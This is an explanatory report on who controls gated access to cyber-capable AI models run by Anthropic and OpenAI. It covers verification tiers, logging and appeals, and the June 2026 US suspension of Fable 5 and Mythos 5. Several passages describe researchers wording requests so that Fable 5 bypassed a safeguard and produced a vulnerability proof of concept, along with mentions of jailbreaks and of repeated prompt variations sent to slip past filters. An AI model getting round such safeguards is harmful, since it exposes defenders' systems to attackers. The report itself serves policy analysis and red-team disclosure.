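# Who Controls Access to Advanced AI Models Run by Foreign Companies, and to Whom They Answer

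## How gated access works and what accountability requires

Gated access means giving an AI model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users. In 2026 AI companies apply it mainly to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, because the skill that helps a hospital defend its network also helps a gang break into it. The company that runs the model, its operator, can grant or withdraw access. The operator must obey the law of its home state, the country where it is based. Many people who want the model live elsewhere, and the government of the user's state may have no part in the decision.

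Two of the main operators of gated models, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), are American. A security team in Lisbon or Nairobi that wants their strongest tools therefore depends on a California company's decision and on US law. People disagree about whether the company, its home government, the user's government, or a shared or independent body should run such a gate. Some think nobody should, because users should not rely on a foreign company's permission.

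### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn and downloaded weights cannot

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can use the model. A developer can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight, or keep it on servers the developer owns or rents and let people send requests over the internet. Those requests go through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

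A hosted model runs on the operator's servers, and users never have a copy of it. Each time a user sends a request, the servers check the account, run the model and send back the text. The operator can cut someone off by disabling their account, which makes their next request fail.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the control that gated access gives developers by distinguishing software as information that people can copy from software as a tool that people can use. A developer who provides only the use of the tool can withdraw access and prevent users from passing the software on, which is impossible once the information has been shared. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) argues that one bad decision to publish weights can therefore create a risk everywhere, indefinitely. When OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API in 2020, it contrasted this with open-source release,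 "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

A developer can also take a middle course by approving people before they download a model or issuing licence keys that expire, though Shevlane considered keys less secure than hosting. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judged gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Hosted models leak too, though to a lesser extent. Users lend out their logins, and a determined user can train an imitation on the model's outputs, which is why operators limit the number of requests.

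An operator that can cut off a criminal's access can also cut off a paying customer's, and a government with power over the operator can make it do either. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for all customers after a US order about foreign nationals.

### From GPT-2 to the cyber programmes of 2026

OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use for disinformation. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, a method called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, says the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, partly with outside research partners. In August 2019 OpenAI was still holding back the largest version, with 1,558 million parameters, and wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use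 of the 774-million-parameter version could change its release plan.

OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could not take back the second model because of anything it learned from the third. Shevlane classed the episode as selective disclosure of information. Releasing smaller models first also limited harmless uses along with harmful ones, because a smaller model is worse at everything.

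GPT-3 was an early example of what Shevlane named structured access. OpenAI approved users and the applications they built, classified uses as generally safe, forbidden or subject to case-by-case review, and could change the rules later. Structured access needs controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls that keep users from copying or altering the model to get around those limits. OpenAI also had motives other than safety. Of the three reasons it gave for the API, income came first and the ability to respond to misuse came third.

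The cyber programmes of 2026 combine staging with hosting. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that by mid-April the company was widening the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and in October it replaced the single level of its verification programme with three.

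Under verified access, two people in 2026 can send the same request to the same model and get different treatment because one of them has proved something about who they are. This makes the proof, and whoever judges it, far more important than they were for GPT-2 in 2019, when every member of the public received the same weak model on the same day.

### The steps of a gate

Gated access begins with an application. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the applicant signs in to a portal, chooses to apply as an individual or an organisation, picks a tier and describes the security work. One administrator applies for the whole organisation and cannot edit or cancel the form after sending it. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks, among other things, whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. The operator alone decides what to ask, and it keeps the answers. A hospital's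 or power company's description of what its security team does and where it needs help is already sensitive.

Applicants then prove their identity or affiliation. An individual shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; an organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the contractor Persona collects and holds the images, while Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can open the records when needed, for example in an appeal. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, citing the company's privacy policy, reports that the data can include the ID number and date of birth. OpenAI also requires individuals to own a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

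Applicants for stronger abilities must also prove competence. Anthropic asks an in-house red team (staff who test their own employer's systems by attacking them) for its leader's name, evidence of a security programme such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of skill such as a professional certificate or published research. A testing firm can use a recognised accreditation instead.

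This step excludes some applicants because of geography, however good their work is. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits acceptable IDs to those from supported countries and territories, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

The operator then approves or refuses the application. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for its middle tier, though high demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. It sets no target for the top tier, where it reviews each organisation "in collaboration with the US government". The company's home state therefore already has a role in its access process, and US officials presumably see at least part of what a foreign applicant submits. OpenAI considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees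 approval.

Approval relaxes the limits on what the model will do, by an amount that depends on the tier.

| Operator and tier | Who can apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack tools |
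| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |

Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion in every tier. The customer's own administrator decides which staff get access. A security firm that defends other people's networks needs a second approval from Anthropic before it can use the programme for clients. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and sends firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme.

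Once the work starts, the operator logs it. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026. ("Covered models" is Anthropic's own label, separate from the US government's category of covered frontier models.) The company says it does this because some attacks show only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic lets some eligible organisations use its Fable models without retention. These models share Mythos's underlying model but have more safeguards. Anthropic also plans to let other organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI's approval does not by default exempt users from retention.

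An automated system reviews those logs first, and by default no Anthropic employee can read them. If the system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged material beyond the 30 days, along with anything the law requires it to keep. A foreign hospital's questions about its own weak points may therefore be held for a month by a company abroad, within reach of legal orders there.

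The last step is revocation. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms for organisations, set under the programme's earlier name, go further and allow the company to suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for the safety, security or integrity of its services or business. An individual can also lose access to Daybreak by switching off the required account security, and must then pass the identity check again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

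OpenAI has acknowledged that a fault in its verification process was its own error. It said that it removed access from the affected accounts while correcting the fault, and that those users would have to reapply under current rules. One user wrote on the company's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had passed verification and lost access a day later without explanation. Such posts are individual, unchecked accounts and don't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with what OpenAI has admitted.

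### Governments, evaluators and working users

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, distinguishes three different kinds of "access" to a frontier model according to who seeks it.

Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, US agencies may examine covered frontier models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and a classified test determines which models are covered. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but its powers are set out in a published law, the EU AI Act. RUSI considers this difference central. Outsiders can read the EU law and argue that the Office has exceeded its powers, but they cannot make the same kind of argument about the US test without a security clearance.

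Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the access they need depends on the test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report written with Google funding, describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the answers, grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights and the training data. Deeper access allows better tests but raises the risk of theft. Evaluators also depend on the company they assess for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering result.

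Working users, such as network defenders, want the model for their jobs. They are by far the largest group, but they have neither a government's authority to demand access nor an evaluator's usefulness to the developer. A defender who loses access during an attack may lose the network, while an evaluator loses only the chance to run a test, so who hears complaints matters most for working users.

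### Three powers under the word "jurisdiction"

Jurisdiction over an AI company can mean any of three powers, and a country can hold one without the others.

The first is the power to make rules, which states use well beyond their borders. US export rules can apply to foreign nationals in other countries, and EU data-protection law can bind a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU. The second is the power to hear cases, which belongs to courts and tribunals. Before it takes a claim against a foreign defendant, a court usually wants some link between the dispute and its own country, such as the company's sales there.

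Enforcement, the third, is tied much more closely to territory. One country's police and bailiffs may not act inside another without its consent. If a Portuguese court ordered an American operator to restore an account, it could fine any local subsidiary or seize any money the company held in Portugal. To enforce the judgment in the United States, the winning party would have to ask an American court to recognise it.

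The home state normally holds all three powers over the operator, because the company's managers, and usually its bank accounts and many of its servers, are within the state's reach. The user's state may have the first two powers but little of the third, enforcement. Its one strong means of enforcement is to block the foreign service on its networks or forbid its institutions to use it. This can punish the company, but it does not help a user who wanted access.

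### Four questions of accountability

Shevlane foresaw the objection that structured access would concentrate power in developers, who have a commercial interest and may answer to no one for their choices. Shevlane replied in part that publishing a model does not really share out that power, because it lets each person use the software but gives them no influence over how anyone else uses it. Shevlane argued that the public can have a say over access only through rules governing it, which governments or independent bodies could set. Kembery and colleagues asked companies to publish their criteria for extending and rolling back access, and asked governments to consider help for "victims of access retraction". RUSI asked who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is available to the people those tiers exclude.

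Accountability, in this setting, means that whoever decides on access must explain the decision to someone able to judge it and change the result. Four questions show how far an arrangement meets that standard:

1. Is there a published rule?
2. Does the person refused learn the reason?
3. Who hears a complaint?
4. What can that body order?

The order of the questions matters because each protection is less useful without the next. A published rule lets applicants prepare, but without a reason they cannot tell whether the operator followed it. A reason is of limited use if complaints go only to the team that made the decision, and even a sympathetic outside body can do little if it cannot order the operator to act. The last three questions cover recourse, which is a way to learn the reason, contest the decision and obtain a remedy.

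An operator that tells every rejected applicant exactly which check they failed also teaches impostors how to pass next time. This is a fair reason to withhold some details, but a much weaker reason to offer no review at all, since a reviewer can see the details without sharing them with the applicant.

Suppose a public hospital in Portugal learns of a flaw in its patient-monitoring software. Its security team asks an AI model to help determine whether an intruder could exploit the flaw. The ordinary version of the model declines, so the hospital applies to the model's American operator for verified access, and the operator refuses.

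The companies' published rules only partly determine who gets access. Anthropic lists its tiers, who may apply and what evidence it wants, so the hospital could see that Defense Access is the tier meant for most operators of critical infrastructure. But for the tier above, Anthropic warns that applicants who match its list are not guaranteed approval, and OpenAI's factors are broad enough to support almost any decision.

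The hospital may well not learn why it failed. Anthropic promises an email with a decision or a request for more information, but does not commit to giving reasons. OpenAI lists common causes of failure, such as a blurry document or a name that does not match the records, but says of its verification checks that "additional details about a specific decision are not available".

Complaints about access go back to the company that made the decision. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Users with banned accounts can submit an appeal form, which Anthropic's own Safeguards team reads, but the company describes no way to appeal a refusal by its cyber programme. OpenAI allows an appeal only if the refusal notice offers one. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*,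 a security researcher wrote that OpenAI had refused them after a successful identity check and that support staff had no way to take the case further. Anthropic had accepted the same researcher immediately.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or grant access. More senior people at either company presumably could, but the published procedures don't require them to review a refusal, and neither company's procedure includes an outside body that can reverse one. If the refusal resulted from a US government order, even those senior people could not lawfully give the hospital access, and it would have to take its complaint to the US government.

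## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. People on every side of the argument over access now cite the episode, though they disagree about some of the facts.

### Two models released on 9 June

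Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against hacking, to the general public. Only a few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 itself, for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to the first Glasswing partners in April. A note by the law firm HSF Kramer confuses this model with Mythos 5, which it dates to April. The order of 12 June covered the June models, but the government and Anthropic had already quarrelled over who could use Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began with 12 American technology and financial firms, added about 40 US software companies, and then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved.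 Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company and it quickly did. At least one foreign organisation had therefore lost access at Washington's request before the June order.

People close to Anthropic say the government knew about the 9 June release in advance. One told Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Another said only, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

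### The Amazon report and the Commerce letter

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also rents it computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past one of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call arranged for another purpose. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

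On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. By about 10 that night, users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Commerce did not announce the terms of the order, which became public because reporters obtained Lutnick's letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. He cited a risk that the models would reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or other countries of concern, but gave no facts to support this. Anthropic said in its *Statement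 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a flaw.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most US controls on exports of civilian technology. It usually controls a product by adding it to a published list, so that any company can look up whether it needs a licence. BIS can act faster and more privately by sending one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a general rule normally involves. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

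Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, from a regulation, is that BIS may send a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia or a few other listed states. The regulation addresses the danger from those countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to the whole world.

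For most foreign users, the licence requirement amounted to a ban. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but under the same regulation BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also set out everything it knows about the military-intelligence use of the item, a requirement poorly suited to civilian users such as a hospital in Portugal.

BIS addressed the letter to Anthropic alone. It had no duty under this procedure to notify the users, who learned of the order from the company or the news. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS had issued the order without an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

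### Toronto, California and Paris

Anthropic needed a licence to keep serving, for example, a Canadian developer in Toronto who pays for Fable 5. Sending a controlled item from the United States to Canada is an export in the everyday sense, and although Canada isn't on the regulation's list of dangerous countries, the letter covered every destination.

The order applied even to someone like a French engineer living in California on a temporary work visa, although nothing crosses a border when the engineer uses the model. The reason is the US rule on deemed exports. According to BIS, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Giving the engineer access was therefore legally an export to France.

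A green card would change the result, because BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt US permanent residents, along with US citizens and protected people such as refugees. If two French engineers did the same job in San Francisco, only the one without a green card would need a licence. If that engineer had become a permanent resident of Canada after leaving France, the export would count as going to Canada. This can matter a great deal when a control applies to only some countries, but it made no difference in June 2026, when the control applied to all of them.

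The US citizen in Paris is harder to classify. An American abroad is not a foreign person, so they would keep access under a test of nationality alone. But Lutnick's sentence covered any destination "or" any foreign person, so read literally, it required a licence for an American in Paris too. Anthropic described the order as one about foreign nationals, which would have let the American keep using the model. Nobody had to settle the question, because all three had lost access by Friday night.

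All three examples assume that answering a question over the internet can be an export. Several lawyers doubt this, and a customer with staff in Canada sued over it later that month.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet service can usually estimate where a connection comes from, but blocking every connection from abroad would have cut off the developer in Toronto and left the French engineer in California online. To stop serving the engineer, Anthropic needed to know their citizenship and immigration status, which it had never had a reason to ask most of its users about.

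Business customers made the problem harder. Many people use a model through software their employer has connected to it, so Anthropic may see only one company account for thousands of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for such companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a foreign employee who used the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated workflow, might also count. Anthropic would have had to ask each customer for its employees' nationalities and trust the answers. It had a few hours on a Friday evening, and any mistake could bring criminal penalties.

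The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could block access to the model for some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

There is evidence that the government wanted a complete shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realised that the models would have to come offline, and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

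HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on citizenship and nationality. If it gathers enough of this information, it could obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals.

### How serious the flaw was

The two sides broadly agree on what Amazon's researchers did. The researchers worded their requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Security teams write such code, known as a proof of concept, to understand a flaw and check that a repair works, but attackers can use it as a starting point. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about these proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown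 rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

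Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But according to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the government's action and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

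The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers extracted from Fable 5. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison tests and gave Moussouris the report. But the company named the models it had tested, so others can check its claim, and the officials quoted in the press offered no test results against it.

Officials may instead have been worried about the much greater abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, one of which Amazon had just shown could be bypassed. One official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. If so, knowing that a weaker model could do the same task would have done little to reassure them. Anthropic replied that bypassing one safeguard had unlocked one minor behaviour and left the dangerous abilities blocked. No tester had found a universal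 jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic had conceded that people would probably find such jailbreaks in future. The two sides therefore disagreed about how strongly a small breach predicts a large one, which Amazon's report could not settle.

### Whether Anthropic had cooperated

The day after the order, Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says Bessent, Lutnick and other senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to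 withdraw the model voluntarily.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also cites a source who said there had been no earlier warning.

The full 24 hours is hard to reconcile with the reported times. Axios reported that Amazon made its call on Thursday night, and the letter reached Anthropic before 5:30 p.m. on Friday. An official told Axios only that talks with Anthropic went on for hours early on Friday, but even that contradicts the company's source, who said the first call came at 1 p.m. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from four members of the House of Representatives, asked Lutnick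 when officials first raised the matter and whether they had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to respond.

Both sides agree that Amodei spoke to officials several times on Friday, argued that the flaw was minor, and kept Fable 5 online until the letter came. Officials saw this as putting a product ahead of safety, while Anthropic considered it a reasonable response to a demand made without written evidence. No published procedure specified how serious a flaw had to be before a company should withdraw a model, so neither side could point to a rule the other had broken.

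Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as more punishment. Others said Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports another explanation, that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos 5. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. Mythos 5 was three days old when the order came, so the suspicion may have concerned the April model instead.

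### The partial return on 26 June

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

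The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were sound, the fix satisfied the government but did little to limit what an attacker could do.

On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that Anthropic could now give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) both quote from the letter. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any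 time".

The letter made access to Mythos 5 depend on whether a user's employer was on a list, rather than on the user's nationality. A French engineer on a work visa could use the model if their company was listed, but an American security researcher at an unlisted company could not. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, stayed under the original order for four more days. Neither news report gave the names in the annex or any criteria for choosing them, so an organisation that was left out had little basis for challenging its exclusion.

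### The conditions of 30 June

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The public again knows the terms from a letter that reporters saw. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
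- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce also kept the power to bring the controls back. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic can try to keep its commitments, but it has no control over whether circumstances change, and the quoted passage does not define which changes would count. A Toronto business that rebuilt its work around Fable 5 in July was relying on a permission that Washington could withdraw as suddenly as before.

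Anthropic's announcement of the same day does not mention that reserved power. The company's commitments, which it describes as a deeper collaboration, go further than the three conditions. Anthropic will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, set aside computing power for the testers' research, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale might have narrowed the argument on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate how serious the flaw was.

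In an August letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five senators complained that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated the settlement "outside of public view". They asked what notice and appeal an affected company would get next time. They also asked whether the administration would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and how it would avoid disrupting access for users in allied countries and for foreign employees judged to pose no security risk.

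Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not return to all its previous users. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners abroad, but said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to them. Two days later, Axios reported that it remained uncertain when and how allied countries would get the company's models.

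## The case for letting the company decide

Anthropic and OpenAI still make most of the decisions about who may use the models best at hacking. They defend this mainly on practical grounds. An operator knows its model better than outsiders do, sees how people use it, can change access within hours and apply one policy to users in many countries. It also has a lot to lose if a customer uses the model for a serious attack.

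### What the operator knows and how fast it can act

Deciding who belongs in which tier requires knowing what each tier makes possible, and the operator learns this first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one break-in. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue approval. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red approval, carried out 95.0%. A mistaken Red approval would therefore give an attacker far more help with this kind of work than a mistaken Blue approval, which adds very little.

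The operator also keeps learning about customers after it approves them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A government licensing office would see an application form, but the operator can compare the applicant's promises with their later requests to the model. OpenAI may therefore limit use of its most permissive models by customers it cannot observe, such as those who want no data kept or who reach the model through another company's platform.

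Access rules also have to keep up with the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, had GPT-5.5-Cyber by May and GPT-5.6-Cyber by August, and has since added GPT-6 Cyber. A regulation written for one of these models could be out of date before the public consultation ended, but OpenAI can change its own conditions in weeks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, and OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

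The argument that the operator bears the consequences of misuse is weaker. A major attack using its model could bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. But under the terms OpenAI set for organisations, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes third parties if anyone breaks the rules using the customer's credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A public hospital is exempt from this clause only if the law forbids it to agree to such terms. The people whose systems an attacker breaks into suffer most of the harm, and they may have no contract with the operator.

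### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic itself picked the first members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when it was published. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100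 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not specify.

This is a reasonable way to ration something scarce. The hospital in Portugal would fail the test, but if the maker of its patient-monitoring software were a partner, the company could find the flaw and fix it for every customer at once. The hospital would still get no help with mistakes in its own network setup, or with software from a small local supplier that also fell below the threshold.

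OpenAI took a broader approach. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company argued against restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners, saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, which it would automate over time.

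OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, about ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. The figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI gives one total for both tiers, and many may have access only to Blue.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise of objective criteria. A computer can check a passport, but someone has to judge whether a small testing firm in Nairobi would strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", one of the factors listed in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

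A company that operates worldwide can still treat countries differently. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. It started with American water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks, and said it intended to extend the model to partner countries in the following weeks.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for its strongest cyber model through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists have a similar programme. A team abroad can now at least ask for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to select it.

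### Rules on location and ownership

Both companies exclude some users because of their location, regardless of the work they do. Anthropic also excludes some because of who owns them. Its terms already barred use in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from those regions, wherever they operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

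Because of the word "indirectly," a clinic in Lisbon would be barred if a Luxembourg holding company owned it and a company headquartered in Shanghai owned most of the holding company. A Chinese citizen working at a Portuguese-owned clinic would not be affected. The Commerce order of June 2026, by contrast, applied to foreign nationals regardless of who owned their employer.

Majority ownership is the clearest case of control, but a firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder could also fall under the rule if that shareholder controlled it. The announcement does not say how Anthropic would decide whether it did, or how the firm could show that it runs its own affairs.

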